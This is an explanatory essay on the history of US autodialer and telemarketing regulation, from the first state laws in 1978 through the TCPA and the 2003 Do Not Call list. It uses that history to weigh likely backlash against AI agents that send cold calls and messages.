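# What the history of autodialers suggests about the backlash against AI agents that contact strangers

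## Autodialers, AI outreach agents and the cost of contacting strangers

An autodialer is a machine that dials telephone numbers without a person dialing each one. US law defines the term more narrowly, and courts have argued over that definition for years. American sales companies began using autodialers in the late 1970s, householders complained, and state and federal governments have written rules about them ever since. Americans still receive billions of automated calls a month. In the last few years, software companies have begun selling AI agents for the same job. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a telephone line, and some of them now write to strangers or call them. Nobody knows yet how hard the public and regulators will push back. Autodialers provide about fifty years of evidence, but how useful it is depends on how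 similar the two cases are.

Two federal agencies do most of the regulating. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees telephone networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive and abusive selling, though its authority does not reach banks, airlines, insurers or telephone companies. The main dates are these:

- **1976.** The first autodialers that play a recorded sales message reach the market, according to *"Junk" Telephone Calls* (1978), an unsigned article in the magazine *Regulation*.
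- **1978.** Alaska, California, Florida, Maryland and Wisconsin pass the first state laws against them.
- **1991.** Congress enacts the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (TCPA), still the main federal law on automated calls.
- **2003.** The FTC opens the national Do Not Call list of numbers that most sales callers must leave alone.
- **2021.** Large telephone companies begin signing calls digitally, under FCC rules, to vouch for the caller's number.
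- **2024.** The FCC rules that the TCPA's limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated voices.

Regulatory lag, the time from a technology's first sale to the first rule that restricts it, was about two years in the quickest states and fifteen years at the federal level.

### What each machine does

Selling to a stranger involves choosing whom to contact and what to say, dialing, and talking. Autodialers and AI outreach agents differ mainly in how much of this work they do.

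The recorded-message dialer automates the dialing and, crudely, the talking. Official papers of the period call it an ADRMP ("automatic dialer recorded message player") or an ADAD ("automatic dialing and announcing device"). The Nevada Legislature's *Junk Telephone Calls* (1978), a background paper for lawmakers, describes a device that dials a series of preselected or random numbers and plays a recording when someone answers. Early models could make up to 1,000 calls a day, with almost no selection of whom to call. In California, telephone solicitors worked from a directory sorted by street address. Any household could have its entry removed for free, and most solicitors then skipped it. A machine that dials through blocks of numbers needs no directory, so removing an entry would not stop its calls. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 93731* (1981) said the device had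 made it possible to "mass-produce the solicitation call," and the state restricted it before the expected surge in calls arrived.

A predictive dialer automates the dialing for live salespeople, who do the talking. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2003) identified timing as its main feature. The software estimates when a salesperson will be free and places calls so that someone picks up at about that moment. Since most calls go unanswered, it dials several numbers for each salesperson. Suppose one person in four answers and the software dials four numbers at once for a single free salesperson. On average one person answers, but about 32% of the time nobody does, and about 26% of the time two or more people do, and the extra ones get a hang-up or silence ("dead air"). Over many rounds, nearly a third of the people who answer don't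 reach a salesperson.

A large call center does much better than that, because the ups and downs average out over many salespeople. Some calls are still abandoned, which the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) called an unavoidable consequence of the technology, and each company can set its software to tolerate more or fewer of them. Predictive dialers are still on sale, and Sytel's *Predictive Dialing Today* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends them for the long-standing reason that they increase talking time per hour.

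An AI agent can do all three jobs. On the phone, speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and synthetic speech voices it. In writing, the agent can research a company, look for signs that it might buy, compose an email, schedule follow-ups, assess the answer and pass a promising lead to a human. These written tasks are listed in *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, a Next Web article from Belkins, a firm that sells outreach to businesses. AI outreach here means unsolicited messages or calls that an AI agent composes and sends.

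Using computers and personal data to choose whom to contact predates AI agents. By 1991 computers assisted an estimated 82% of American businesses that ran telemarketing campaigns, and vendors sold lifestyle data on as many as 50 or 60 million people, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act* (1991). AI agents can also write a different message for each person and respond to what that person says back. This removes one old objection to automated calls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991) held recorded calls to be a greater nuisance than live ones partly because they "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways." The objections about volume and cost remain.

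### The arithmetic of unsolicited contact

Let *c* be the cost of one contact, *m* the profit on one sale before contact costs, and *r* the share of contacts that end in a sale. The sender makes money when *r* × *m* is greater than *c*, so the break-even response rate is *c* / *m*.

A recorded-message dialer that makes 1,000 calls a day makes 250,000 calls in a year of 250 working days. If its purchase price is written off over that year, each $1,000 adds 0.4 cents to the cost of a call. A live solicitor in 1991 averaged about 60 calls a day. At that year's federal minimum wage of $4.25 an hour, an eight-hour day cost $34, or about 57 cents a call. Neither figure includes telephone charges.

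Retell AI's *AI Voice Agent Pricing* gives a list price of 7 cents a minute for an AI caller. Retell AI adds half a cent per number dialed for calls placed in batches, so a one-minute conversation in a batch costs 7.5 cents. Bland, a competitor, charges up to 14 cents a minute, according to *AI voice agent pricing*, a comparison by Dasha, another vendor. The full cost may be higher. Clouser (2026), in *Voice AI pricing*, estimated that list prices show business buyers only about 30% of the real bill, with the rest going to add-ons, setup work and staff to supervise the system. Clouser was writing for Bland, which has an interest in making other companies' prices look misleading, but the estimate is useful as a high figure.

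| Caller | Cost per call | Break-even at $20 profit per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded-message dialer, 1991, per $1,000 of machine price | 0.4 cents | 1 sale in 5,000 calls |
| Live solicitor, 1991, minimum wage | 57 cents | 1 in 35 |
| AI caller, 2026, one minute at list price | 7.5 cents | 1 in 270 |
| AI caller, 2026, if list price is 30% of the bill | 25 cents | 1 in 80 |

The $20 profit is an arbitrary round number, and a different figure would change every row by the same factor. The price of the 1991 machine also makes little difference, because the machine would have had to cost around $140,000 for its cost per call to match the live solicitor's.

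Telephone charges narrow the cost gap between the machine and a live solicitor. At an assumed ten cents a call in charges, the machine costs 10.4 cents a call and the solicitor 67, so the solicitor costs about six times as much rather than 140 times. This helps explain why the Senate committee attributed the growth in complaints to a fall of more than 40% in long-distance rates as well as to the machines. It also means that today's AI caller is not obviously cheaper per call than a recorded-message dialer was, though it is cheaper than a person and can do some of what the person did.

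The response rate to cold email limits how much a sender can spend on each message. Belkins counted replies to more than 7.5 million cold emails sent in 2025 and found an average reply rate of 0.45%. If one reply in ten led to a sale (an assumption), a sender would need about 2,200 emails per sale. With a profit of $20 per sale before email costs, the sender could spend at most 0.9 cents per email. With a profit of $2,000, which is plausible for a business contract, the limit would be 90 cents, enough to pay for a good deal of automated research on each recipient.

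These sums leave out the recipients' time. If one machine calls 1,000 people a day, and each answers and listens for thirty seconds before hanging up, it uses more than eight hours of their time a day, while costing the sender $4 a day for each $1,000 of its price. The sender has no reason to count time that other people lose. Sometimes recipients also paid money. In 1991, cellular customers paid for incoming calls, and fax machine owners paid for the paper on which unsolicited advertisements were printed.

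The industry's answer, which the Direct Mail/Marketing Association gave to the California regulator, was that the cost of calling pushes companies toward people who are likely to say yes. That is partly true. By 2003, as a commenter told the FCC, working from lists had become far more cost-effective than dialing numbers at random. But predictive dialers connect calls to live salespeople, whose wasted minutes are expensive. Companies have less reason to be selective when a wasted contact costs less, so the pressure is weaker in each row of the table with a cheaper caller.

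The Belkins article describes a cycle this could lead to, in which cheaper messages lead senders to send more, recipients give each message less attention, and reply rates fall, so senders send even more. In the company's own data, the reply rate fell from 0.50% in the first half of 2025 to 0.40% in the second, though the article acknowledges that this does not prove AI caused the fall.

### What counts as backlash

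Officials were already using the word "backlash" in 1978, when the Nevada paper described "a backlash of consumer complaints" about the new dialers. Anger is hard to date, so it helps to define backlash by four things that leave a record: complaints, avoidance, legal rules and technical filters.

Complaints are the easiest evidence to count but probably also the easiest to misread, because the total depends on how many people know where to complain. The FCC received just over 2,300 complaints about telemarketing in the year before the 1991 law, when autodialers were calling 7 million Americans a day, by one estimate.

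People tried to avoid the calls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress Caps Faxes, Phone-Sales* (December 1991) describes a Manhattan resident who hung up at once on any "robot." Others bought unlisted numbers. The share of numbers that were unlisted rose 30% nationwide between 1984 and 1991, although people have other reasons for wanting one, and a machine dialing in sequence reaches them anyway. In *Regulating Commercial Telephone Solicitations* (1978), Baer, a physicist who had petitioned the FCC to look into the machines, objected that avoidance puts the burden on the wrong person. He argued that people should not have to buy an answering machine or unplug the phone to be left in peace.

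Like legal rules, most technical filters, which block or sideline a contact before the recipient has to deal with it, can be dated. In 1978 the Nevada paper discussed whether telephone exchanges could identify sales calls and block them. Email providers now do something similar. Google advises bulk senders to keep spam reports below 0.1% of messages and never to let them reach 0.3%, or three complaints per thousand. The average sender in this business gets four or five replies per thousand.

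Each of these shifts some of the recipient's burden back to the sender. Avoidance and filters lower the response rate. Legal rules raise the cost of a contact, though perhaps not by much. A $500 penalty that falls on one call in 100,000 adds half a cent per call, which more than doubles the 0.4-cent figure for the machine but makes almost no difference to a live solicitor. Complaints affect the sender indirectly, by prompting rules and filters. How quickly and how well this works is mostly an empirical question.

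The evidence comes from several kinds of sources, which have different gaps. Legislative papers record the early complaints, laws and arguments, with dates, but people who testify tend to have a grievance or a business to protect. Agency rulemaking files show why regulators dropped one approach for another. Surveys, economic studies and complaint counts can show whether people noticed a difference after a rule took effect. Honeypots, which are sets of unused telephone numbers that researchers monitor, record calls whether or not anyone complains, but they don't measure how people feel about the calls. Court and enforcement records give names, call volumes and penalties, but only for callers who were caught.

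The record on AI agents is much shorter than the one on autodialers. It consists of rules on AI voices, polls and experiments on how people respond to machine callers, and a few case reports, which can show that something happened but not how often. The history of fax, text and email, and of telephone rules in other countries, helps test whether the American autodialer was a typical case.

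## Legislative records, 1977 to 1991: from the first complaints to a federal law

Complaints about sales calls are older than the autodialer. In 1965 Morey McDaniel, a Stanford law student, asked California's utilities commission to let people refuse such calls through a mark in the directory, but the commission turned him down. Baer, who proposed nearly the same idea twelve years later without having heard of McDaniel, blamed the rejection on pressure from advertisers and telephone companies and on too few consumers speaking up in favor.

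By 1977 more people were complaining about sales calls, though nobody knew how many. That February Virginia's General Assembly passed a resolution about citizens who resented the calls, and acknowledged that there seemed to be no studies of how much the calls bothered people. The state then asked its telephone companies to look into the problem. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Unsolicited Commercial Telephone Calls* (1978), 16 of the 21 small independent companies received no complaints in May and June 1977. The other five served cities such as Charlottesville and Bristol, or the suburbs of Washington. The large company that ran the other 80% of the state's telephones reported some public concern.

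The Virginia commission also saw why the usual remedy for nuisance calls did not work against sales calls. A telephone company could warn someone who called repeatedly and then cut off their service, but a sales call usually came once, so the intrusion was over by the time anybody complained.

### The petition of August 1977

Virginia's resolution did not mention autodialers, which had been on sale for at most a little over a year. Autodialers became the focus that August, when Baer and the Citizens Communications Center, a Washington group, petitioned the FCC. They asked it to consider restricting recorded-message dialers, to give subscribers a way to refuse sales calls, and to require each recording to begin by announcing that a machine was calling. They also wanted special telephone rates that would make sales campaigns pay the full cost of their calls. Those rates would have directly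 raised the sender's cost per contact, but Congress included nothing like them in the 1991 act.

Baer conceded to the California regulators in March 1978 that companies had apparently bought few of the machines in the state. Industry spokesmen took this as proof that the proceeding was an overreaction. Baer thought it was the best reason to hurry, because rules are easier to make before a device is well established, and engineers could still design the next models to skip the numbers of people who had refused such calls. State Senator C. Lawrence Wiser, who sponsored Maryland's law, likewise wanted to outlaw the machines "before people in the state put a lot of money into them," as the Nevada Legislature quoted him.

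The telephone companies objected mostly to the directory symbol, calling it unduly burdensome and predicting that other groups would demand their own. Baer replied that the companies had just spent a year adding second names to listings for free, which was more work than printing an asterisk. AT&T argued more persuasively that sophisticated advertisers bought specialized lists and never opened the directory. Baer answered that they should have to open it, and compared the excuse to that of a football player who roughs the passer because he didn't look to see who had the ball. The national Do Not Call list of 2003 likewise requires callers to check it.

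The FCC opened an inquiry in March 1978 and received more than 1,000 comments, which the magazine *Regulation* described as overwhelmingly in favor of a ban or severe restrictions. People were therefore complaining well before the machines were widely used, though it is less clear what they were complaining about. Live salespeople were already making an estimated 7 million calls each business day, and the commenters were self-selected. Some had probably never heard a recorded sales call and were angry about live ones, or about what they had read in the newspaper. Baer attributed the change since 1965 to better-informed consumers as well as more intrusive selling.

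### Five state laws in 1978

Alaska acted first, when its governor signed the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to junk telephone calls* (1978) on March 20, ten days before the FCC released its notice of inquiry. About 25 states considered bills on telephone selling around this time, and five passed them.

| State | Date in 1978 | Rule for recorded sales calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Signed March 20 | Only with prior written consent |
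| Wisconsin | Published May 11 | Only with consent, in any form |
| Maryland | Signed May 16 | No dialer with a recording for the sole purpose of selling |
| Florida | During the year | No machine that selects numbers, dials them and plays a recording |
| California | During the year | Prior consent, or a live operator who first asks permission |

Baer had asked for an opt-out rule, under which callers may contact people until told to stop, for all commercial calls, whether made by a person or a machine. He thought giving each subscriber a choice was better than a ban. The legislatures instead passed bans or opt-in rules, under which callers need permission first, and applied them only to recordings. These bills were probably easier to pass, since few businesses owned a machine and thousands employed salespeople.

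The bills in Congress, none of which passed, were closer to Baer's idea. They would have let people refuse all commercial calls, exempted charities, political parties and pollsters, and limited fully automated sales calls to one minute. Offenders would have faced a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, though in the version Baer described, only after ten subscribers had complained in writing within two weeks.

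California shows the difference between the two kinds of rule most clearly, because its utilities commission considered both. On February 22, 1978, the commission opened one investigation into dialers and another into telephone selling in general. It restricted dialers within the year, and the legislature ratified the decision so quickly that nobody tested the commission's authority. The investigation into telephone selling ran until November 1981 and produced no rule.

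In that second case, an administrative law judge had recommended protecting households that removed themselves from the street-address directory solicitors used. As many as a quarter of the households in the white pages had done so. The judge expected someone would eventually sell a list that included them. The California Public Utilities Commission found no complaints that this had happened, did not believe market forces would make it happen, and recommended that the industry regulate itself. By 1991, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, hundreds of companies were selling software for telemarketing databases, and some had programs that sorted listed numbers to find the gaps, which were likely to be unlisted homes. The committee had also looked at self-regulation. The Direct Marketing Association, the industry's trade body, had run a voluntary do-not-call list for several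 years, and 82 of its 3,800 members used it.

The state laws had loopholes from the start. The Maryland General Assembly's *An Act concerning Automated Dialing Systems* (1978) covered only machines that callers used for the "sole purpose" of selling, so a recording that opened with a few survey questions might have escaped the ban. The General Assembly's *Laws of Maryland* (1979) extended the ban to surveys whose results feed directly into sales. It is unclear whether callers had already used the loophole or legislators had only anticipated it.

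The larger gap in state laws was calls from other states. The Virginia commission warned in early 1978 that a substantial share of recorded calls could come from outside the state, which would leave any Virginia plan only partly effective. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 301, Laws of 1977* (1978) applies to interstate calls that customers in the state receive, although the Nevada paper describes it as a law about calls within the state. Wisconsin may not have had the power to enforce its rule on interstate calls, since the Senate Commerce Committee took the view in 1991 that states have no jurisdiction over them.

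### Why the FCC declined to act

In a 1978 notice, the FCC asked how a sales call compares with a billboard, junk mail or a salesman at the door, and whether being able to hang up is enough protection. That October the commissioners sent their staff back to gather firmer information, including how many unsolicited calls crossed state lines and how the state laws were working.

In May 1980, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's summary of the order, the FCC held that it had power over all solicitation calls, including those within a single state. It reasoned that the field did not need uniform national rules, so each state could decide for itself about calls inside its borders. The FCC predicted that there would be only a few calls between states, and concluded that the federal government had no need to regulate.

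The 1991 House report is evidence against that prediction. By then, 18 states prohibited recorded-message dialers for selling and 23 restricted them. The House committee found that callers avoided these laws by putting their phone centers in another state, or by shifting calls between local and interstate lines to find the loosest rules. The Senate committee also judged that the state laws had limited effect because they applied only within each state.

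Neither committee counted the interstate calls. The closest measurement is a survey that the telephone company Bell Atlantic ran between July 1988 and October 1989, asking residential customers in five states and Washington, D.C., about annoying calls. The share who mentioned computer or advertising calls ranged from 13% in Virginia to 21% in Maryland, which had banned recorded sales calls ten years earlier. At best, this suggests that Maryland's ban was not working. The category was broader than recorded messages, and Bell Atlantic was collecting the data in connection with its plans for Caller ID, a service whose appeal depended partly on people being bothered by calls.

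The FCC's first decision not to act may have been right for 1980, when long-distance calls were still expensive and only a few states had laws that callers could avoid by dialing from another state. During the decade, long-distance calls became cheaper and more states passed laws, partly because the FCC had left local calls to them. Each law gave callers a new reason to dial from somewhere else. The FCC looked at the matter again in 1986 and again decided to do nothing, which is harder to defend. As late as July 1991, its chairman, Alfred Sikes, told the Senate committee that continued monitoring might be preferable to a law.

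In 1978, *Regulation* noted that supporters of federal rules expected inertia or the telephone companies' lobbying power to be a bigger obstacle in the states than in Washington. But the states acted faster than the federal government.

### What Congress heard

Serious work on a federal law resumed at the end of the 1980s. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telemarketing practices* (1989) records a hearing that May on three bills. The House passed a bill in that Congress, but the Senate adjourned without taking it up. Both chambers tried again in 1991, and writers on the subject still tend to quote the figures in their committee reports from that fall.

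The House committee found that more than 300,000 solicitors called more than 18 million Americans every day. These figures cover all telemarketing, most of it by live salespeople. The committee assumed 60 calls per solicitor, so it counted each call as a different person. Over 250 working days, the total comes to 4.5 billion calls a year, or about 51 for each of the country's 88.4 million residential lines. A study by Ameritech, another telephone company, estimated that 90% of Illinois customers got sales calls, and that those customers averaged 36 a year. Some of the 18 million calls went to businesses, so the two figures are reasonably consistent and the committee's total is believable.

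The figures for autodialers are less reliable. The Senate committee reported that "certain data indicate" that more than 180,000 solicitors used the machines to reach more than 7 million people a day. Time magazine gave the same numbers but credited the House committee and described the users as businesses. That is very unlikely, because the House committee put the number of businesses that actively telemarketed at a little over 30,000. If the users were individual solicitors, they made up 60% of the 300,000 solicitors, yet the Senate committee also said that most telemarketers did not make recorded calls to homes. Seven million people divided among 180,000 users is also only 39 each per day, fewer than a live solicitor reached, even though a machine could dial 1,000 numbers a day. About 7,000 machines working at full capacity would have been enough. Perhaps the count included dialers that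 fed calls to live staff, or machines that sat idle for most of the week. The House committee's vaguer statement that the systems made millions of calls every day is safer to rely on.

Both committees relied on examples to show harm. The worst was the seized line, when a recording kept playing after the person had hung up and the telephone stayed dead. The House committee wrote that a dialer could hold a line until its message finished. According to FCC testimony in the Senate report, the network could take up to 32 seconds to signal a hang-up, and the bill gave the machine another five seconds to release the line. Baer had explained in 1978 that older telephone exchanges kept a line open until the caller hung up. A live salesperson heard the click and put the receiver down, but a machine had to wait for the signal. The fault therefore lay partly in the exchanges, and newer equipment was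 already removing it, but a held line could still keep someone from calling an ambulance.

Machines that dialed through blocks of numbers also reached hospitals, fire stations and police departments, and could tie up every line of a business at once. Neither report gives a count of such incidents. Steve Hamm, who ran South Carolina's consumer affairs department, told the Senate subcommittee about a simpler objection. He said people who received the calls wished they had a human being to slam the telephone down on, since doing it to a computer "does not have the same sense of release."

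Complaint totals depended heavily on who was counting. Florida's consumer office received about 250 written complaints and 500 telephone complaints a month about unsolicited calls, or about 9,000 a year. The FCC counted about 2,300 for the whole country. The House committee admitted that no single body collected all the complaints and that the bodies collecting them used methods that were not comparable.

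A committee report is also written to get a bill passed. The House subcommittee heard ten witnesses from nine organizations, and the staff chose which surveys to cite, including a Roper poll on what Americans found annoying. The record is good evidence of what Congress had been told and what it believed, but poor evidence of how many people didn't much mind the calls or were glad of them. The Virginia commission suggested in 1978 that lonely or disabled people might welcome the calls, but nobody seems to have followed this up. The White House looked at the complaints and, according to Time, thought there were too few to justify a law.

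### What the act banned and whom it spared

Congress finished the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act* on November 27, 1991, as a compromise between the two chambers' bills. It made four main changes:

- Callers may not play a recorded or artificial voice to a home without the consent of the person called, except in an emergency or where the FCC makes an exemption.
- Without consent or an emergency, they may not use an autodialer or a recorded voice to reach emergency lines, hospital rooms, wireless numbers or any service that charges for incoming calls, as the FCC (2012) later summarized the provision.
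- They may not send unsolicited advertisements by fax.
- People who receive illegal calls can seek damages of up to $500 for each.

The act's definition of an autodialer came from the Senate. The House bill defined an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator, dial them, and play a recorded message without a live operator. The Senate's version left out the recorded-message requirement, so the definition courts have argued over depends on how the machine handles numbers.

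Congress could not settle what to do about live sales calls, so the act let the FCC choose between a national database of people who objected and a requirement that each company keep its own list. The House committee favored the national database. In April 1991 the FCC had estimated that it would cost $1 million to $6 million to develop and less than $600,000 a year to run. By December, The Christian Science Monitor reported, FCC officials were talking of $70 million to build it and $20 million a year to run it. The reason for the jump is not on record. A spokesman for the Direct Marketing Association said he didn't believe the FCC wanted the job.

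The two committees had opposite ideas about exemptions. The House committee, which was mainly concerned with live selling, concluded that people disliked sales calls because they were numerous and unexpected. It exempted calls from a company to its own customers because those calls are at least partly expected. An exempt call had to come within a reasonable time of the customer's earlier dealings with the company and be substantially related to them, so buying a shirt from a catalogue did not allow the company's unrelated divisions to call. The company also had to stop calling any customer who asked it to.

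The committee used the same reasoning for charities and political groups. State agencies said that complaints were mostly about commercial calls, and the committee added that calls from nonprofits surprised people less. But it offered little evidence that people expect a call from a charity they have never given to, and charities may have drawn fewer complaints simply because they made fewer calls. Its constitutional reason was stronger, because the Supreme Court gives charitable and political speech more protection than advertising. Pollsters stayed outside the rules because they were not selling anything. They had also drawn few complaints, and a survey that could not reach people on a do-not-call list would have a distorted sample.

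The Senate committee objected mainly to the recorded voice, whoever was using it, and its bill covered commercial, political, religious and charitable recordings alike. Telemarketers asked for exceptions for recordings used to tell people an order was ready, collect a debt, or ask someone to hold for an operator, and the committee refused them all. It did drop a requirement that consent be in writing. Treating all speakers the same was also its legal strategy, since courts more readily accept limits on the manner of speech than on its content. The committee cited *Kovacs v. Cooper*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on sound trucks in 1949.

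The final act used the Senate's approach for recorded voices and the House's for live sales calls. It also let the FCC exempt from the recorded-voice rule noncommercial calls and commercial calls that carried no advertisement and did not harm privacy. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1991) had opposed the Senate's companion bill on live sales calls because nobody had shown that its benefits would exceed its costs. In *Statement Signing Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, Bush (1991) said that his administration had opposed this act too, but that he signed it, on December 20, because it gave the FCC ample authority to preserve legitimate practices, including automated calls to existing customers.

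### Measuring the lag

The lags of about two years for the first states and fifteen for the federal government both start from one sentence in *Regulation*, which gives the year of the first sales but not the month. Alaska's governor therefore signed the state's law 15 to 27 months after the first sale, and the federal act came 15 to 16 years after that sale.

Most states took longer than Alaska. Forty-one had some law on recorded-message dialers by 1991, so nine still had none after fifteen years. The federal law took fifteen years, but federal regulators knew of the problem early. Baer's petition reached the FCC within 20 months of the first sale, and the FCC had studied the question and refused the petition by May 1980. More than eleven of the fifteen years came after that refusal.

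## Regulatory records, 1992 to 2008: how the national Do Not Call list came about

When the FCC issued its rules under the 1991 act in October 1992, it rejected a national list of people who objected to live sales calls. About 240 parties had commented, including 83 newspapers, 25 trade associations and six consumer groups.

### Why the FCC chose company lists

The FCC compared five methods: a national list, a special telephone prefix for sales callers that people could block, directory marks of the kind Baer had proposed, limits on calling hours, and a separate list kept by each company. Most commenters opposed the national list, mainly because of its cost, which they estimated at $20 million to $80 million for the first year and up to $20 million a year after that. American Express said the FCC's much lower early estimates had left out the cost of gathering the numbers, updating them and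 telling the public about the list.

There were other objections. Nearly a fifth of telephone numbers changed each year, so the list would always be partly out of date. People who had paid for an unlisted number would have to reveal it to the callers they wanted to avoid. Anyone who signed up would also stop getting calls they wanted.

The cost objection looks weak in hindsight. The $20 million a year comes to about $670 for each of the more than 30,000 businesses that sold by telephone, in an industry whose sales the FCC put at over $400 billion. The problems of accuracy and privacy were real, but the company that ran Florida's state list told the FCC that it could easily expand the list to the whole country. The FCC also accepted that telemarketing's success proved that most people wanted to choose among callers, but the sales proved only that some people bought.

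Under the company lists, people who wanted sales calls to stop had to ask each company that called them. The company had to record the request and train its staff to respect it. At first it had to keep the request permanently, but the FCC cut the period to ten years in 1995 and five in 2003. A request usually did not cover the company's affiliates. The FCC liked this method because companies would bear the cost, many of them already kept such lists, and people could refuse one caller without refusing all of them.

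Critics pointed out that nothing stopped the first call. Each of those 30,000 businesses could legally call a household once, even if the household refused every caller. At one call a day, those calls would take more than 80 years.

In an exception that became important later, the FCC also let companies play recorded sales messages to their own customers without asking first. It reasoned that these calls did not harm privacy and that customers had in effect invited them. Anyone who had ever made an inquiry counted as a customer.

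### What changed by 2002

In 1994 Congress also gave the FTC a role, telling it to ban patterns of calls that a reasonable person would find coercive or abusive of privacy. The agency's Telemarketing Sales Rule, in force from the end of 1995, used the same company-by-company method. When the FTC reviewed the rule in 2000, consumers said that companies ignored their requests not to be called or hung up on them mid-request, and that they could not check whether a company had recorded a request. They could sue, but only if they had kept notes of who called and when, and even those who won had trouble collecting the money.

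Telemarketing calls also appear to have more than tripled, from 18 million a day in 1991 to over 60 million by 2002. The Direct Marketing Association told the FTC in 2002 that a million sales staff might be attempting 104 million calls a day, with up to 41% failing to reach anyone who stayed on the line, which leaves about 61 million. James Miller, an economist who had chaired the FTC in the 1980s, and his colleagues estimated that consumers answered 16 billion calls a year, or about 65 million per working day. Both estimates use industry figures, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Telephone sales grew much less, from $435 billion in 1990 to just over $600 billion, according to the FCC. This fits the idea that companies aim less carefully when calls get cheaper, though the sales totals include sales to businesses.

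Predictive dialers made many of these calls possible. They also weakened companies' own do-not-call lists, because someone who picks up the phone and hears silence or a click cannot ask the caller to stop and usually doesn't know whom to report.

The FCC received over 11,000 complaints about telemarketing in 2000 and 2001, or about 5,500 a year, compared with 2,300 in the year before the act. Its online fact sheet on sales calls may be a better sign of public interest. The page got 162,000 hits in February 2002, while the agency's second most popular fact sheet got 5,422. Private Citizen, a group that campaigned against telemarketing, estimated that Americans spent $1.4 billion a year on Caller ID to avoid sales calls, although many sales callers blocked their numbers.

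States had meanwhile tried the methods the FCC turned down. Florida set up a list in 1987. Alaska and Oregon required telephone companies to print a black dot in the directory beside the names of people who wanted no sales calls. Few states followed over the next decade, but five passed do-not-call laws in 1999 and six in 2000, and by August 2002, 27 states had them. Oregon had by then replaced its dots with a list. Some states charged residents to join. Georgia, for example, charged $5 for two years. New York's list held more than two million numbers, and Missouri's and Indiana's held more than a million each.

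### The industry's case against a national list

In January 2002 the FTC proposed a national list and received about 64,000 comments, roughly 44,000 in favor and 15,000 opposed. Gottschalks, a department-store chain, submitted almost 15,000 of the comments from its own customers. About 11,500 of these customers supported the list, and more than 13,000 wanted Gottschalks to be able to call them anyway. The store had an obvious interest in the result, but the two answers are compatible, because people can want strangers to stop calling without minding a call from a shop they use.

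The industry argued that its own voluntary list was enough, and that it covered banks and charities, which the FTC could not regulate. But companies could ignore that list, and the Direct Marketing Association could punish only its roughly 5,000 members.

The industry's more serious argument was that the list would eliminate jobs. Outbound telemarketing accounted for $274 billion in 2001, by the association's count, and it employed many women, members of minorities, people leaving welfare and residents of small towns. Some firms said they might lay off up to half their staff. The FTC noted that they had offered no analysis to support this. It also argued that the list could help companies by sparing them calls to people who didn't want to be called.

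That last argument is partly right. If the people who sign up almost never buy, companies lose little by not calling them. But some people who dislike sales calls do buy when they get the right one, and one person can sign up the whole household. The industry's position also had a problem, because if people valued the calls as much as it said, few would join the list and few jobs would be at risk.

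Companies had the most success arguing that they should be allowed to call existing customers who were on the list. The FTC's draft allowed this only if the customer had given the company permission. Companies replied that inertia would keep most people from giving permission, which was probably true. But inertia had helped the companies under the 1992 rules, when people who disliked the calls had to make the effort to stop them. Every state list except Indiana's had an exemption for existing customers, and the FTC added one. Charities also persuaded the agency to exempt their paid fundraisers, partly on free-speech grounds, though these fundraisers still had to honor individual requests to stop.

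The FTC first interpreted its rule as prohibiting all abandoned calls from predictive dialers. Companies said this would effectively ban the machines. The Direct Marketing Association's guideline was 5%, and consumer groups wanted zero. The FTC settled on 3% of answered calls, measured per day for each sales campaign, and required a recorded message naming the seller when no salesperson came on the line within two seconds. California regulators had found that most responsible users were already near 3% or could easily get there. At the call volume Miller estimated, a 3% limit would still have allowed about 500 million abandoned calls a year.

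The FTC announced the final rule in December 2002. In January 2003 its chairman, Timothy Muris, asked Congress for authority to charge callers for the list, as he explained in *The Do Not Call Amendments* (2003). The House voted for that authority 418 to 7 in February. Congress also told the FCC to make its rules as consistent as possible with the FTC's.

The FCC adopted the list that June, extending it to companies outside the FTC's jurisdiction and to calls within a state. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2003) explained why the agency had changed its mind since 1992. It compared the old estimate of up to $80 million with the $18.1 million that Congress had just approved, and credited better technology and the states' experience. But the low end of the 1992 estimate was $20 million, close to the amount Congress approved.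 The changes in design were more convincing. The new list would hold telephone numbers without names, and a monthly check would remove numbers that had been reassigned.

### How the list works

1. **Registration.** A person calls a free number from the telephone they want to register, or uses a website. Any member of a household can register its number, and cellphone numbers are eligible. Registrations were originally due to expire after five years, but Congress removed the limit in early 2008, before any had run out.
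2. **Access.** A company that wants to make sales calls identifies itself and pays an annual fee based on how many area codes it needs. The first five are free.
3. **Removal.** The company deletes the listed numbers from its calling lists. At first it had to use a copy of the list no more than three months old. Congress then told the agency to shorten this, and since January 2005 the limit has been 31 days, under a rule the FTC issued in 2004.
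4. **Exemptions.** Charities, political callers and pollsters may still call. So may a company for 18 months after a purchase or three months after an inquiry, and any company with the person's signed permission. A customer can end a company's exemption by telling it to stop, even while continuing to buy from it.

A company that called a listed number risked a fine of up to $11,000 per call. The Direct Marketing Association said it supported a national program but objected to a fee of more than $7,000 a year for the whole list. Muris put the cost of buying all the state lists separately at $10,139 (Myron, 2003, *A Call To End Them All*), so a national list was cheaper only if it replaced them. The FTC negotiated with the states to merge their lists into the national one rather than overriding them, and expected this to take 12 to 18 months in some cases.

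### The launch and the court challenge

The list opened on June 27, 2003. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days, about 85% of them online. By September 30 the total was 51,968,777, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*. This was nearly a third of the country's 166 million residential numbers, and the FTC had expected at most 60 million in the first year. Some of the numbers may have come from state lists, which the FTC had offered to import. Signing up was free and took a few minutes, so the total doesn't measure how strongly people wanted fewer calls. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view in 1992 that most people wanted to pick and choose among callers.

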